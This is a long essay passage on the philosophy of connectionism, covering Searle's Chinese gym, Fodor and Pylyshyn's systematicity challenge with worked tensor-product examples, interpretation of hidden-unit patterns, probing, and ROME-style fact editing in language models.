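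The comparison with brains is less decisive than it looks, because it uses "syntactic" in two senses. Brains are syntactic in the sense that processes at the level of neurons don't depend on meaning. Searle's third premise uses a stronger sense, that a program consists only of its form, and he can deny this of a brain. De Sousa draws a related distinction with the example of a falling stone, which conforms to the law of gravity without following it as a rule.

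Internal structure also doesn't determine what a pattern means. Suppose we swap the labels "hot" and "cold" on the first and last units of the distributed code for drinks. The pattern for coffee then means beer, the pattern for cocoa means lemonade, and vice versa. The patterns overlap as they did before, and the new reading is as consistent as the old one. A larger network may have fewer such symmetries, but its internal structure would still show only how its states relate to each other.

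The exchange of coffee and beer in the thermos example shows that a pattern matters given a particular set of weights. With other weights, the same pattern would do something else, so its role depends on the rest of the system, as a symbolic token's does. The caffeine program treats COFFEE differently from LEMONADE because of the expressions and rules that involve it. Chalmers considered this the most promising reply on behalf of symbolic systems, and allowed that their content might lie in the interactions among tokens. If so, networks lose much of their advantage over symbolic systems.

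Locating meaning in a network's patterns rather than its tokens therefore answers one version of Searle's argument, because the patterns could have meaning even if the tokens have none. But this does not explain how patterns get meaning, and Chalmers acknowledged that the emergence of semantics from syntax "is indeed a mystery".

Smolensky had suggested a different source of meaning. In his view, a system's internal states represent its environment correctly to the extent that they help it meet its goals in a wide range of conditions. He thought that a thermostat is not a cognitive system only because its goals and conditions are too few. De Sousa objected that complexity is irrelevant, because a thermostat's purpose belongs to its designers or users. He proposed that a state truly represents something only if it exists because evolution selected it for that role. That might explain why cells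 in the eye represent edges, but it would rule out representation in artificial networks, regardless of their patterns.

### The Chinese gym

In 1990 Searle adapted his Chinese room argument to connectionism. He replaced the room with a gym full of people who know no Chinese, carrying out the operations of a network's units and connections. Together they could give correct answers in Chinese, but none of them would understand the language, and Searle held that the gym as a whole could not learn what the words mean either. He also argued that, since a conventional computer can simulate any network, the man in the original room could do so by hand and still not understand Chinese.

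Copeland, in *The Curious Case of the Chinese Gym*, found two gaps in this reasoning. The step from the people to the gym is invalid, just as it would be invalid to infer that a company doesn't export clothes because its cleaner has never sold any. Searle had tried to close this gap in the original argument by having the man memorize the whole program, so that the system became part of him. Copeland replied that part of a person might be able to do something the person cannot. He imagined researchers who install a theorem-proving program in a small area of someone's brain and read its proofs through wires, while that person has no idea what the proofs mean.

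The other gap is in the inference from the gym to the network. Searle himself had insisted that a simulation can lack the properties of the thing it simulates, as a simulated storm makes nobody wet. By the same reasoning, a simulation's lack of understanding does not show that the original lacks it. Copeland allowed an exception for computational processes, since a sufficiently exact simulation of such a process is that process. But he thought it fanciful that people passing coloured tokens could exactly simulate a network with perhaps a thousand million million connections.

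This second criticism applies to fewer networks than the first. It relies on a difference between a network and a step-by-step simulation of it, but Chalmers noted that almost all connectionist models run as programs on conventional computers. Language models do too. A person with enough time could carry out the same arithmetic, and would then be doing what the computer does instead of simulating it. The criticism of the inference from part to whole still applies, because the person would be only one part of the system. It does not show that such a system understands anything, and Copeland did not claim that it does.

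### Networks that may not compute

Searle's premises are about programs, and it is unclear whether networks execute programs. *Connectionist Computation* (2007), by the philosopher Gualtiero Piccinini, sets out three claims that cannot all be true: typical connectionist systems compute, computing requires executing a program, and connectionist systems do not execute programs. According to Piccinini's note on the paper, of the same title and year, Martin Roth argued in 2005 that at least some networks do execute programs. Piccinini instead denies that computing requires executing a program.

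The exclusive-or network fits Piccinini's view well. Its hidden unit turns on only when both inputs are on, which makes it an AND gate, a standard component of digital circuits. It computes its output from its inputs without reading any stored instructions. In *Some Neural Networks Compute, Others Don't*, Piccinini treats ordinary digital computers as very large networks of logic gates, and so as neural networks that compute in the classical way. He argues that other networks compute in a non-classical way, and that still others do not compute at all. He thinks brains may well be among those that do not compute.

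*The Resilience of Computationalism* argues that connectionism is compatible with the view that the mind is a computer, since connectionism in its broadest sense claims only that processes in neural networks help to explain cognition. Connectionists seem to reject computation altogether mainly to readers who equate it with a language of thought. Like symbolic models, most connectionist models explain an ability as computing outputs from inputs that represent something.

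A connectionist could make a more radical break by proposing that a network's states represent things and change according to an equation without computing anything, just as a stone falls according to an equation without calculating its speed. Whether this is possible depends partly on how broadly we define computation. For Chalmers, a physical system implements a computation if its causal structure mirrors the computation's formal structure, and neural networks are one of the formalisms for specifying computations. On this account, every physical system implements some computation, including a stomach, although that is not what makes the stomach's activity digestion. Copeland doubted that even "symbolic computation" has an exact definition and suggested judging new systems by their similarity to clear examples.

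Searle's premise about programs would not apply to a network that did not compute, but his gym argument still would. Copeland observed that if either of Searle's arguments against connectionism worked, it would rule out cognition in every connectionist system, whether or not the system runs a program.

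## How a vector can hold a structure of roles and fillers

Anyone who can think that John loves Mary can also think that Mary loves John. In 1988 Fodor and Pylyshyn based their main argument against connectionism on facts like this one. If a network represents a thought as a set of active units, one each for John, Mary and loving, then both thoughts activate the same units. To tell them apart, the network must also represent who loves whom.

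### The challenge from systematicity

Fodor and Pylyshyn asked readers to imagine learning English from an enormous phrase book. A learner could memorize "Granny's cat is on Uncle Arthur's mat" and not know how to say that Uncle Arthur's cat is on Granny's mat. Native speakers never have gaps like this, and the traditional explanation is that they build sentences from words and phrases. If "John" and "the girl" are both noun phrases, a grammar that allows "John loves the girl" also allows "the girl loves John". Fodor and Pylyshyn explained systematic thought the same way. They were prepared to bet that animals' minds are mostly systematic too, because otherwise we would often find animals that could learn to choose a picture of a square larger than a triangle but could never learn to choose one of a triangle larger than a square.

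An older argument for mental symbols started from productivity, the ability to understand an unlimited number of sentences. Connectionists could reject that premise, because nobody ever understands more than a finite number of them. Systematicity is harder to deny because it concerns thoughts people actually have.

One possible fix is to give the network separate units for "John as subject" and "John as object". Fodor and Pylyshyn objected that these two units have no more in common with each other than with a unit for "has a handle", so nothing explains why a mind with one should have the other. The fix also fails for longer thoughts. If someone believes that John loves Mary and Bill hates Sally, the active units are those for John and Bill as subjects, Mary and Sally as objects, loving, and hating. The same six units are active for the belief that John hates Sally and Bill loves Mary, and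 for two other combinations. Finer features, such as "subject of a loving of Mary", would separate the four beliefs, but a mind would then need about as many features as there are sentences.

Fodor and Pylyshyn accepted that a network can support structured symbols, for example by implementing a Turing machine. They therefore argued, as described earlier, that a network either fails to explain systematicity or merely implements a symbolic system.

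In *Connectionism and compositionality*, Chalmers (1993) replied that Fodor and Pylyshyn's argument proves too much. They showed that a network with one unit per concept cannot represent structure, then stated briefly that the same is true if each concept is a pattern over a cluster of units. If that were right, no network could represent structure, not even one that implements a Turing machine. Chalmers concluded that the error must be in the step from single units to patterns. That step assumes that each concept has a fixed place in the network, but a concept's pattern can change or move depending on its role. Some readers take Fodor and Pylyshyn to be arguing instead that only symbolic systems have the right kind of parts, but Chalmers thought this version assumes its own conclusion.

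### Binding fillers to roles

Smolensky (1987), in *Analysis of Distributed Representation of Constituent Structure in Connectionist Systems*, described a general method for building such patterns, the tensor product representation. He developed it at length in *Tensor Product Variable Binding and the Representation of Symbolic Structures* (1990). The method treats a structure as a set of fillers, such as the words of a sentence, each paired with a role, such as subject or object. Every filler and every role has its own vector. To bind a filler to a role, we multiply each number in the filler's vector by each number in the role's vector, which gives their tensor product, f ⊗ r. The sum of these products represents the whole structure:

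T = Σ f_i ⊗ r_i

McCoy, Soulos and colleagues (2026), in *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks*, use the sentence "cats chase dogs" to show why binding is necessary. If a network only adds the word vectors, "dogs chase cats" gets the same total, because addition ignores order. For example, if cats is (1, 3) and dogs is (2, 1), they add up to (3, 4) in either order.

Now let the subject role be (0.6, 0.8) and the object role (0.8, −0.6). If we leave out the verb, the tensor product representation of "cats chase dogs" is four numbers, which could be the activations of four units.

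| Unit | From cats as subject | From dogs as object | Activation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 × 0.6 = 0.6 | 2 × 0.8 = 1.6 | 2.2 |
| 2 | 1 × 0.8 = 0.8 | 2 × (−0.6) = −1.2 | −0.4 |
| 3 | 3 × 0.6 = 1.8 | 1 × 0.8 = 0.8 | 2.6 |
| 4 | 3 × 0.8 = 2.4 | 1 × (−0.6) = −0.6 | 1.8 |

These activations form a matrix with rows (2.2, −0.4) and (2.6, 1.8). The matrix for "dogs chase cats" has rows (2, 1) and (3, −1), so the two sentences now have different representations.

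To find the subject, we multiply the matrix by the subject's role vector, a step called unbinding. The first row gives 2.2 × 0.6 − 0.4 × 0.8 = 1, and the second gives 2.6 × 0.6 + 1.8 × 0.8 = 3. The result (1, 3) is the vector for cats. Multiplying by the object's role vector gives (2, 1), the vector for dogs. Both answers are exact, although none of the four numbers stands for cats or dogs and every unit helps represent both.

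Unbinding works here because each role vector has a length of 1 and the two are at right angles. Multiplying by the subject role r₁ gives f₁(r₁ · r₁) + f₂(r₂ · r₁), which equals f₁ because the first dot product is 1 and the second is 0. If the roles aren't at right angles, the result includes some of the wrong filler. For example, if the subject role is (1, 0) and the object role is (0.6, 0.8), multiplying by the subject role gives cats plus 0.6 times dogs. We could still recover cats exactly by multiplying by (1, −0.75), which has a dot product of 1 with the subject role and 0 with the object role. Such a vector exists for every role as long as the roles are linearly independent, meaning that none is a weighted sum of the others.

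Two dimensions allow only two independent roles. Suppose we return to the original roles and add a verb role, (1, 0), filled by "chase", (3, −1). Unbinding the subject now gives (2.8, 2.4), which is closer to dogs than to cats. Larger networks can hold more roles, and according to Smolensky their performance declines gradually as a structure exceeds their capacity. McCoy and colleagues, who look for tensor products in trained models, note that unbinding can still be highly accurate when the roles are not independent.

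Most earlier networks had kept roles separate. NETtalk, which learned to pronounce written English, had a separate pool of input units for each of seven letter positions. This arrangement is in effect a tensor product with local roles. If the subject role is (1, 0) and the object role is (0, 1), the columns of the matrix are the vectors for cats and dogs. Smolensky wanted distributed roles as well as distributed fillers, so that networks could use the full power of distributed representation when processing structure.

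The method can handle Fodor and Pylyshyn's examples. John as subject and John as object use the same filler vector, so 10,000 words and 10 roles require 10,010 vectors instead of 100,000 unrelated features. A whole structure can also be a filler. We can bind "John loves Mary" to the role of first clause and "Bill hates Sally" to the role of second clause, which keeps the four combinations distinct. The drawback is that each level of nesting multiplies the number of units by the number of dimensions in the role vectors. If fillers have 100 dimensions and roles have 10, a simple sentence takes 1,000 units and a sentence containing such sentences takes 10,000.

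When patterns are bound by multiplication, the cosine between two bound patterns is the cosine between their fillers multiplied by the cosine between their roles. In the example above, the roles are at right angles, so cats as subject and cats as object have a cosine of 0. This is an extreme case of the dependence on context in the coffee example. If a unit learns to respond to cats as subject, its new weights have no effect on its response to cats as object. Overlapping roles would let some of this learning transfer, but would complicate unbinding. Martin and Doumas (2019), in *Tensors and compositionality in neural systems*, argue that a brain that relied on multiplication for binding could not achieve the compositionality of human thought and language.

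### Whether the constituents can cause anything

Fodor and McLaughlin objected that the constituents of a tensor product are only "imaginary". In the caffeine program, the symbol COFFEE is physically present in the expression (CONTAINS COFFEE CAFFEINE), so a rule can respond to it. In the network above, only the four activations are physically present. The vector (1, 3) is not the activity of any units until something unbinds it. Fodor and McLaughlin argued that absent constituents cannot cause anything, and so cannot explain why thought is systematic.

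Smolensky wanted the processing to consist of many soft constraints acting on the units at once, rather than serial rules that take a structure apart, and he did not expect the constituents to act as separate causes. On this view, a symbolic structure usefully describes the information the units encode. Removing the first item from a list, for example, would be a mathematical relation between two patterns, not a step in a program. In *Tensor Products and Split-Level Architecture*, Guarini uses this division between levels to argue that connectionists can explain systematicity without implementing a classical architecture.

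An operation can depend on roles without unbinding anything. For example, if we multiply the matrix for "cats chase dogs" by a matrix with the rows (0.96, 0.28) and (0.28, −0.96), we get the rows (2, 1) and (3, −1), which represent "dogs chase cats". The multiplication swaps the subject and object without first extracting the vectors for cats and dogs. The same weights would swap any other subject and object, including words the network has never encountered.

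This counts against the claim that a constituent must be explicitly present to have an effect. Changing the subject changes the output just as a symbolic rule would predict, although the subject has no units of its own. Whether it has its own units also depends on a rather superficial choice of role vectors. Reflecting the local roles (1, 0) and (0, 1) in a suitable line turns them into (0.6, 0.8) and (0.8, −0.6). Linear operations such as this one give equivalent results with either set of roles if we adjust the weights to match, as with the rotation of a transformer's residual stream. It would be odd if constituents could have effects under one choice of roles but not the other.

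However, the calculation also supports the second half of Fodor and Pylyshyn's dilemma. Applying the swapping matrix is equivalent to unbinding each filler and binding it to the other role, so a symbolic rule describes the operation exactly. By the standard of causal abstraction in the previous section, this small network implements the rule. To avoid the dilemma, Smolensky needs networks that process these patterns in ways that symbolic rules describe only approximately.

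Fodor and McLaughlin demanded that systematicity follow necessarily from the theory, and this demand does not depend on what is physically present. They allowed that Smolensky could wire a network so that it can represent "John loves Mary" if and only if it can represent "Mary loves John". But he could equally well wire it to pair the first thought with a completely unrelated one.

Chalmers called this a red herring, because a brain with slightly different wiring might not be systematic either. He thought the relevant question was whether a systematic network would develop under any reasonable conditions. A full explanation would need to identify a property that makes networks systematic and show how development reliably produces it. He said connectionists had identified the property but had not shown how development produces it. That gap is substantial, because Fodor and McLaughlin were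 asking for the developmental explanation.

But symbolic theories have a similar gap. A program could contain the symbols JOHN, LOVES and MARY and a grammar that allows JOHN only before the verb. Its expressions would have literal parts, but it could not represent Mary loving John. So literal parts alone do not guarantee systematicity either, and a symbolic theory must also explain why the mind has the right grammar.

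### Van Gelder's two kinds of compositionality

The philosopher Tim van Gelder described the disagreement in more general terms. A compositional scheme needs general and reliable procedures for building complex representations from parts and for recovering those parts. In concatenative compositionality, the parts are also physically present in the whole, as words are in a written sentence. Functional compositionality requires only the procedures.

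For example, we could give cats the number 1 and dogs the number 3, and represent a sentence by 2 to the power of the subject's number times 3 to the power of the object's number. "Cats chase dogs" is then 2¹ × 3³ = 54, and "dogs chase cats" is 2³ × 3¹ = 24. Factorizing 54 recovers which word is the subject and which is the object, though neither 1 nor 3 appears in it. This code is functional but not concatenative, and so is a tensor product with distributed roles. Van Gelder argued that networks with such codes can explain systematicity without a language of thought.

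Lormand conceded that these codes have no syntactic parts, but he compared them to abbreviations used to save space on a blackboard. Suppose a system stores an abbreviation for "there is a cup with coffee and white sugar" and has to use it to plan breakfast. According to Lormand, the system must first expand the abbreviation, which may look nothing like the one for a can with coffee and white sugar. Once it has symbols for the cup, the coffee and the sugar, and a record of how they fit together, it is using a language of thought. The system could instead link its abbreviations directly to each other, but then it would have to learn each case separately. It could not apply a general rule, such as "if you want some X and it is in container Y, find container Y", to tea in a bag.

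Lormand's argument works well against the number code, in which similar sentences can have very different numbers. It is weaker against tensor products, because similar fillers in the same roles give similar patterns, and one matrix can swap the roles of any two fillers without expanding the pattern. So whether a system can use structure directly depends on the particular code, not on whether the code is functional or concatenative.

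### Turning active sentences into passive ones

Smolensky designed the tensor product code by hand. In an experiment published in 1990, Chalmers tested whether a network could directly use structure in a code that another network had learned. The task was to turn active sentences, such as "John loves Michael", into passive ones, such as "Michael is loved by John". Five choices each for subject, verb and object gave 125 active sentences and 125 passive ones.

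Chalmers first trained a recursive auto-associative memory (RAAM), a type of network designed by Jordan Pollack, to compress the sentences. Each word started as a local code over 13 units. The RAAM took three codes at a time, or 39 numbers, passed them through 13 hidden units, and learned to reproduce the original 39. The pattern over the hidden units served as a compressed code for the three items. In a passive sentence, the RAAM first compressed phrases such as "is loved" and then used the results to compress the whole sentence. Every sentence ended up as a pattern over 13 units, and the RAAM learned to decode all 250 patterns correctly.

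A second network, with 13 input, 13 hidden and 13 output units, learned to transform the pattern for an active sentence directly into the pattern for its passive version. Chalmers trained it on 75 randomly selected pairs and tested it on the other 50 active sentences. The RAAM decoded all 50 outputs as the correct passive sentences. Performance was also perfect from passive to active.

Chalmers argued that the second network must have been sensitive to the structure in the patterns, because a network that had only memorized 75 pairs would do no better than chance on new ones. He also concluded that it was not implementing a symbolic algorithm, because such an algorithm would have to extract the words first. His first conclusion is well supported, but the result does not establish the second. The swapping matrix has no separate extraction step either, yet a symbolic rule describes it exactly.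 Accuracy alone does not show what the second network's hidden units were doing.

The test was also easier than it sounds, because the RAAM's training had included all 250 sentences and only the second network was tested on new ones. *Distributed representations for extended syntactic transformation* reports that Chalmers had noted that a RAAM generalized only to a limited extent when he trained it on a random sample of the sentences. The paper attributes this more to the codes for individual words than to the RAAM's design, and reports that 100% generalization is possible on Chalmers's original material.

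In 1994, Hadley set a stricter test, strong systematicity, which requires a network to handle a word in a position where it never appeared during training. People do this easily. After hearing "Mary saw the wug", we can say "the wug saw Mary". Hadley concluded that none of the six models he examined, including Chalmers's, had clearly shown this ability. In Chalmers's experiment, the chance that a random selection of 75 sentences would include none with a particular name as subject is about one in a trillion. A tensor product network can pass Hadley's test if someone sets its weights by hand, as the swapping matrix shows. It is much harder to get a network to learn such weights from examples that never include the word in its new position.

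Chalmers did not present his experiment as a model of human learning, because people can learn to form the passive without hearing more than half of all possible sentences. A few years later, *On being systematically connectionist* reported no known case of a major supporter of the classical view conceding in print that connectionists had a non-classical explanation of systematicity.

Chalmers thought connectionism would survive even if its account of compositionality turned out to be classical, because perception, memory and motor control seem to depend much less on compositionality. He imagined two behaviourists, Fido and Pavlovian, who tell the first cognitive psychologists that they must either ignore conditioning or admit that they are merely implementing behaviourism.

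## How meaning is read from patterns of activity

Smolensky knew which features made up his pattern for coffee because he had labelled the units himself. Hidden units that a network learns on its own have no such labels, so researchers in the 1980s began interpreting their patterns of activity by looking for inputs that produce similar patterns.

### Grouping the hidden patterns

In cluster analysis, a researcher runs many inputs through a trained network and records the pattern each one produces over the hidden units. Each pattern is a point in activation space, which has one dimension per hidden unit. A program joins the two closest points into a group, then keeps joining the closest pair of points or groups until all the points belong to one tree. The researcher then looks at what the inputs on each branch have in common.

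Terrence Sejnowski and Charles Rosenberg applied this method to NETtalk, the network that learned to pronounce written English. Laakso and Cottrell (1998) describe the result in *How Can I Know What You Think?* The patterns for a hard "c" and a "k" fell into the same group, and the highest branches of the tree separated vowels from consonants.

Jeffrey Elman's 1990 network learned to predict the next word in simple sentences. It received one word at a time, together with a copy of its previous hidden pattern, which served as a memory of the sentence so far. Each word had a local code, so all words were equally far apart at the input. Elman averaged each word's hidden patterns across all its contexts and clustered the averages. Nouns separated from verbs, nouns divided into animate and inanimate, and animate nouns divided into humans and animals.

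Thornton (1994), in *The Worrying Statistics of Connectionist Representation*, questioned how much such trees reveal. Finch and Chater had found linguistically meaningful groups of the same kind by analysing the statistics of text directly. Elman's network also found these groups, but any method that is sensitive to which words occur near each other can find them without using grammar.

A tree can also hide structure. In the distributed code for drinks, coffee is equally far from cocoa, which is also hot, and from beer, which is also bitter. A program that builds a tree has to pair coffee with one or the other, so the tree shows either temperature or taste as the main division, even though the code treats the two alike.

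### Vectors, clusters and whole spaces

Even a clear tree does not show what carries a meaning in the network. It could be a single activation vector, with each unit contributing its own meaning to the whole. But two networks that start from different random weights usually end up with different hidden units, so on this view they would rarely share a meaning, even if they gave the same answers.

The philosopher Paul Churchland proposed that patterns close together in activation space have similar meanings. On this view, a pattern's meaning depends on its position relative to all the other patterns. This would explain why people recognize a word faster just after seeing a related one.

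Jerry Fodor and Ernest Lepore called this view state-space semantics and attacked it in 1992. They argued that if every meaning depends on every other, two people who differ in any thought differ in all of them, and communication becomes impossible. Churchland could answer that similar meanings are enough, but measuring similarity requires a common space. Fodor and Lepore held that two spaces are the same only if their dimensions have the same meanings, but the theory was supposed to explain when meanings are the same.

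Laakso and Cottrell replied that we can compare two networks without matching their dimensions. We measure the distance between every pair of patterns in each network and correlate the two lists of distances. Suppose one network has two hidden units and represents red, orange and yellow as (0, 0), (3, 4) and (6, 8). The distance is 5 from red to orange, 5 from orange to yellow, and 10 from red to yellow. Another network has one hidden unit and represents the same colours as 0, 0.1 and 0.2, so its distances are 0.1, 0.1 and 0.2. The correlation is 1, although the networks differ in size and scale.

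They tested the method on networks that sorted 627 colour samples into red, yellow, green, blue and purple. Each network received the samples in one of four codes. Three codes represented 12 measurements of reflected light as decimals, as 96 binary digits, or as bumps of activity over groups of five units. The fourth gave only the sample's number in a list ordered by colour. With three hidden units, correlations were above 0.87 between networks that used the same code and above 0.8 between those that used different codes for the light measurements. Networks that used the numbering code matched the others somewhat less well.

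In another experiment, Laakso and Cottrell varied the number of hidden units, using either all 61 original light measurements or a variant of the numbering code. Networks with one or two hidden units failed to learn. The table gives the results for networks with three to ten hidden units.

| Patterns compared | Correlation of distances |
|---|---|
| Light measurements: input and hidden layer | 0.23 |
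| Light measurements: hidden layers of different sizes | 0.93 |
| Numbering code: input and hidden layer | 0.33 |
| Numbering code: hidden layers of different sizes | 0.93 |
| Hidden layers of networks with different codes | about 0.3 |

The hidden layers had not simply copied their inputs, and their size made little difference. Laakso and Cottrell thought shorter training probably explained the low figure in the last row.

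However, the correlation can be high simply because training on the same labels pulls samples of one colour together and pushes different colours apart. Suppose a fifth of the pairs share a colour and have a distance of zero in both networks, while the other distances average 1, with a standard deviation of 0.2, and vary independently in the two networks. The correlation is still about 0.83, even though different colours that are close together in one network are no more likely to be close together in the other.

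Researchers now compare much larger networks, and brains, in similar ways. The Transmitter's *Mind over metrics* criticizes the excess of competing measures. One of these, representational similarity analysis, also compares how two systems arrange their responses, but Dujmović, Bowers and colleagues showed that it can mislead researchers about mechanisms. Townsend (2023) extended Laakso and Cottrell's method to networks with more varied settings and used it to evaluate several theories of how networks represent things, including Churchland's.

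In *Representation in LLMs*, Mallory distinguishes between all the dimensions along which a medium may vary and the smaller set that the operations using it respond to. This helps explain why similarity can mislead, because distances in activation space include all the variation, even any that later layers ignore.

Shea (2007), in *Content and its vehicles in connectionist systems*, proposed that meaning is carried by clusters of activity vectors, rather than by single vectors or the whole space. He argued from the fact that trained networks often classify new inputs correctly. These inputs produce new vectors, so a list of what the old vectors meant would not explain this success. If the new vectors fall into existing clusters, we can say that the network treats the new inputs like the old ones, and succeeds because they share a relevant property. A cluster's meaning is the task-relevant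 property that its members share and that distinguishes them from other clusters. The network can misrepresent an input, as when a consonant produces a vector in a cluster for vowels.

Fodor and Lepore objected that an extra hidden unit adds a dimension of meaning, so networks of different sizes cannot share contents. Their objection assumes that each unit has its own meaning. If clusters of activity patterns carry the meanings instead, networks of different sizes can form the same clusters, and Laakso and Cottrell's results suggest that some do.

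But clusters are not always the right groups. In the nine-feature example, cluster analysis would probably group coffee in a cup with tea rather than with coffee in a can, yet the roaster unit responded similarly to both coffees. Almost any weights produce similar responses to nearby patterns, as Shea's proposal requires, but training can also produce weights that give similar responses to distant patterns.

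### Information and use

In hypothesis (22) of his article, Smolensky suggested that a system's states represent correctly to the extent that they help the system meet its goals. This criterion does not depend on distances. If the goal is prediction, a state is correct to the extent that it leads to correct predictions. Smolensky accepted that we generally cannot trace a failure to one state, because each state works as part of a large causal system. His hypothesis therefore provides a criterion for when a system as a whole represents its environment well, but gives little help in finding out what a given pattern means.

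One way to find out what a pattern means is to measure the information it carries. *Representation in large language models* (Yetman, 2025) defines this as mutual information, I(R, z) = H(R) − H(R|z), where H(R) is the average uncertainty about the internal state R, and H(R|z) is the uncertainty that remains once we know the feature z. Suppose half of all drinks are hot, and a unit turns on for exactly those. Our uncertainty about the unit is 1 bit, and knowing whether the drink is hot removes all of it, so the unit carries 1 bit of information about temperature.

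In the weakest sense of "representation" that *Use and usability* (2026) describes, any state that carries information about something represents it, whether or not the state affects behaviour. By this standard, a person's heart rate represents how excited they are.

Suppose a second unit also comes on for hot drinks, and the output unit has a weight of 1 from the second unit and 0 from the first. We can read the temperature perfectly from either unit, but switching off the first doesn't change the output, because the network doesn't use the information there.

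To find information in larger networks, researchers usually train a probe, a small classifier that predicts some property from the activations. For example, a probe might use a word's vector in a language model's residual stream to predict whether the word is a noun. A probe's success does not by itself show that the network computed the property, because the probe may have computed it. A probe with a hidden unit of its own can learn exclusive-or from the two raw inputs, before the network has computed anything. A linear probe only applies a threshold to a weighted sum, so it cannot do this, which is one reason researchers often prefer linear probes.

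Linear probes can still memorize. With 2,880 dimensions, as in the larger gpt-oss model, a linear probe can generally fit any yes/no labels, even random ones, for up to 2,881 patterns. Researchers therefore test the probe on new examples. If those examples contain words from the training set, the probe may succeed by having memorized a label for each word. As a further control, researchers give every word a random label and train another probe on those labels. If it does almost as well, the original probe's success is weak evidence about how the network represents nouns. Probing an untrained copy of the network shows how much information was available before training.

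These controls help to show that the information is in the activations, but not that the network uses it. To test whether it does, researchers have to change the activations and check whether the behaviour changes as it should if the activations have the supposed meaning. Kenneth Li and colleagues did this in 2023 with Othello-GPT, a small transformer they had trained only on lists of moves in the board game Othello. According to Yetman, 99.99% of its moves were legal, and the figure was still 99.98% when Li and colleagues left a quarter of the game tree out of its training, so it could not have memorized all the positions it faced. Probes recovered the state of the board from its activations. When Li and colleagues altered the activations to represent a different board, the model's predictions shifted towards moves that were legal on that board.

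*Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing* (Harding, 2023) proposes three criteria based on these considerations. On this account, a pattern represents a property if it carries information about the property, the system uses that information to perform its task, and the pattern could in principle misrepresent the property. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) adopts these criteria and explains "use" as requiring that representations cause the model's behaviour.

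Yetman still requires a state to carry information about the feature it represents, but replaces the other requirements. The system must be able to use the information, doing so must enable robust behaviour related to the feature, and the state must play a causal role in that behaviour. Yetman allows one representation to serve many tasks, because a map of Toronto should help to explain any trip across the city. A printed map also carries information about the ink that the factory had in stock, but it does not represent the ink, because nobody uses the map for anything related to ink.

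Yetman also drops misrepresentation as a requirement, arguing that accuracy alone does not explain success. A driver who uses only highways does just as well with a map that is wrong about everything else. I don't think this example counts against Harding, whose criterion only requires that error be possible. The map is wrong about the side streets because it represents them, whereas information by itself cannot be wrong.

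Geiger and colleagues show how to apply the idea of error to a trained network. Suppose a network almost always behaves like their circuit for checking whether inputs match. For one pair of different inputs, however, its internal state is the one for "same", and it gives the wrong answer. The state then misrepresents the pair, which helps explain the mistake. This also qualifies Smolensky's claim that failures have no particular location, since we can sometimes replace one state and see whether the answer becomes correct.

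### Looking for beliefs in the weights

A pattern of activity lasts only while the network processes an input. The weights store the information that the network keeps between inputs. Ramsey, Stich and Garon (1990) argued in *Connectionism, Eliminativism and the Future of Folk Psychology* that in some networks, nothing in the weights corresponds to a single belief.

A network with 16 input units, four hidden units and one output unit learned to judge 16 propositions, such as "Dogs have fur" (true) and "Fish have legs" (false). Training continued until the output was above 0.9 for every true proposition and below 0.1 for every false one. The network also correctly accepted "Cats have legs" and rejected "Cats have scales", neither of which was in its training set. A second network learned the same propositions plus one more. The two sets of weights differed in many places, and no particular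 difference corresponded to the extra proposition.

In everyday psychology, beliefs are separate causes. If Inspector Clouseau concludes that the butler did it, he may have relied on his belief that the train is out of service, his belief that the hotel is closed, or both. Ramsey and colleagues argued that it makes no sense to ask which stored propositions their networks used to produce an answer, because many weights contribute to every answer and each weight helps to store many propositions. They also argued that networks storing "Dogs have fur" have no common feature that connectionist theory can describe. They concluded that if human memory works this way, beliefs do not exist, just as there is no caloric, the fluid that scientists once identified with heat. Stich had already drawn the same conclusion about mental symbols in *From connectionism to eliminativism*, a commentary on Smolensky's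 article.

*Folk Psychology and Cognitive Architecture* objects that a theory can fail to support our ordinary concepts without showing that they are false. For example, quantum physics has no concepts of tables and chairs, but it does not imply that tables and chairs do not exist.

One reply is that each proposition has its own point in activation space. For example, "Dogs have fur" gives the first network's hidden units activations of 21, 75, 73 and 12, on a scale from 0 to 100. Ramsey and colleagues answered that people believe things for years without thinking about them, while a network has only one pattern of activation at a time. They also argued that a belief could not be the network's lasting disposition to produce a certain pattern, because the same weights underlie all such dispositions and none can act without the others.

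Laakso and Cottrell compared the distances between activity patterns and found that networks with very different weights can arrange their patterns similarly. This gives connectionists a common feature they can describe and measure, which is a better answer to the claim that the networks have nothing in common. But these patterns occur during processing, so their similarity does not show that a network stores its beliefs separately.

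Ramsey and colleagues conceded that their networks might store propositions separately in some hidden way, and that discovering this would seriously undermine their argument. They compared this to a word processor, which can erase one sentence without changing the others, even if that sentence is scattered across the computer's memory. Researchers have since tried something similar with language models.

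*Memory in Large Language Models* (2025) reviews the best-known attempt to locate and edit a fact in a model, a method called ROME. To find where the model recalls a fact, ROME's designers first ran it normally, then scrambled the vectors for the subject so that the model lost the answer. They then repeated the scrambled run, each time restoring one internal state from the normal run. The states that brought the answer back showed where to edit. *CounterMoral* (2026) explains that ROME then makes a rank-one change to the weights of a single layer, so two vectors determine the whole change.

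Let W be the matrix of weights from a layer's neurons to the residual stream, and let k be the neurons' pattern of activity when the text mentions the Eiffel Tower. The layer adds Wk to the stream. To make the model place the tower in Rome, the layer must add a different vector, v. Changing the matrix to W + (v − Wk)uᵀ makes it add v, for any vector u whose dot product with k is 1. For another pattern k′, the output changes by (v − Wk) multiplied by the dot product of u and k′.

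Suppose k is (1, 0) and the pattern for another landmark is (0.6, 0.8). The other landmark gets 60% of the change if u is (1, 0) and none if u is (1, −0.75). The same method recovers a filler exactly even when two roles are not at right angles. To disturb other facts as little as possible, ROME chooses u using statistics about the patterns that ordinary text produces.

Editing one fact in a neural network can alter every weight in a matrix, so the fact has no weights of its own. Yet the edit can leave many other facts nearly as they were. A fact can therefore be changed separately even though it isn't stored in a separate place, which is easy to miss when comparing weights one by one.

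The separation is imperfect. The original ROME could make a model collapse after many edits in a row. A revised version, r-ROME, addressed this problem and also did better on single edits, with an overall score of 92.22 against 89.32. This suggests that the editing method caused at least part of the problem. A successful edit does not prove that the old fact was stored where the edit was made, because the new weights might override information from elsewhere.

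Someone who came to believe that the Eiffel Tower is in Rome would stop expecting to see it from the Seine. *Do Language Models Have Beliefs?* (2021) therefore tested whether changing one belief in a model also changes the beliefs it entails, while leaving unrelated ones alone. Later tests of these "ripple effects" found that edited models often kept the old answers to related questions. Editing thus weakens the claim that distributed weights cannot store facts separately, but it often changes something closer to an association between a subject and an answer than to a belief that a person could reason from.

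## What single hidden units have been found to mean

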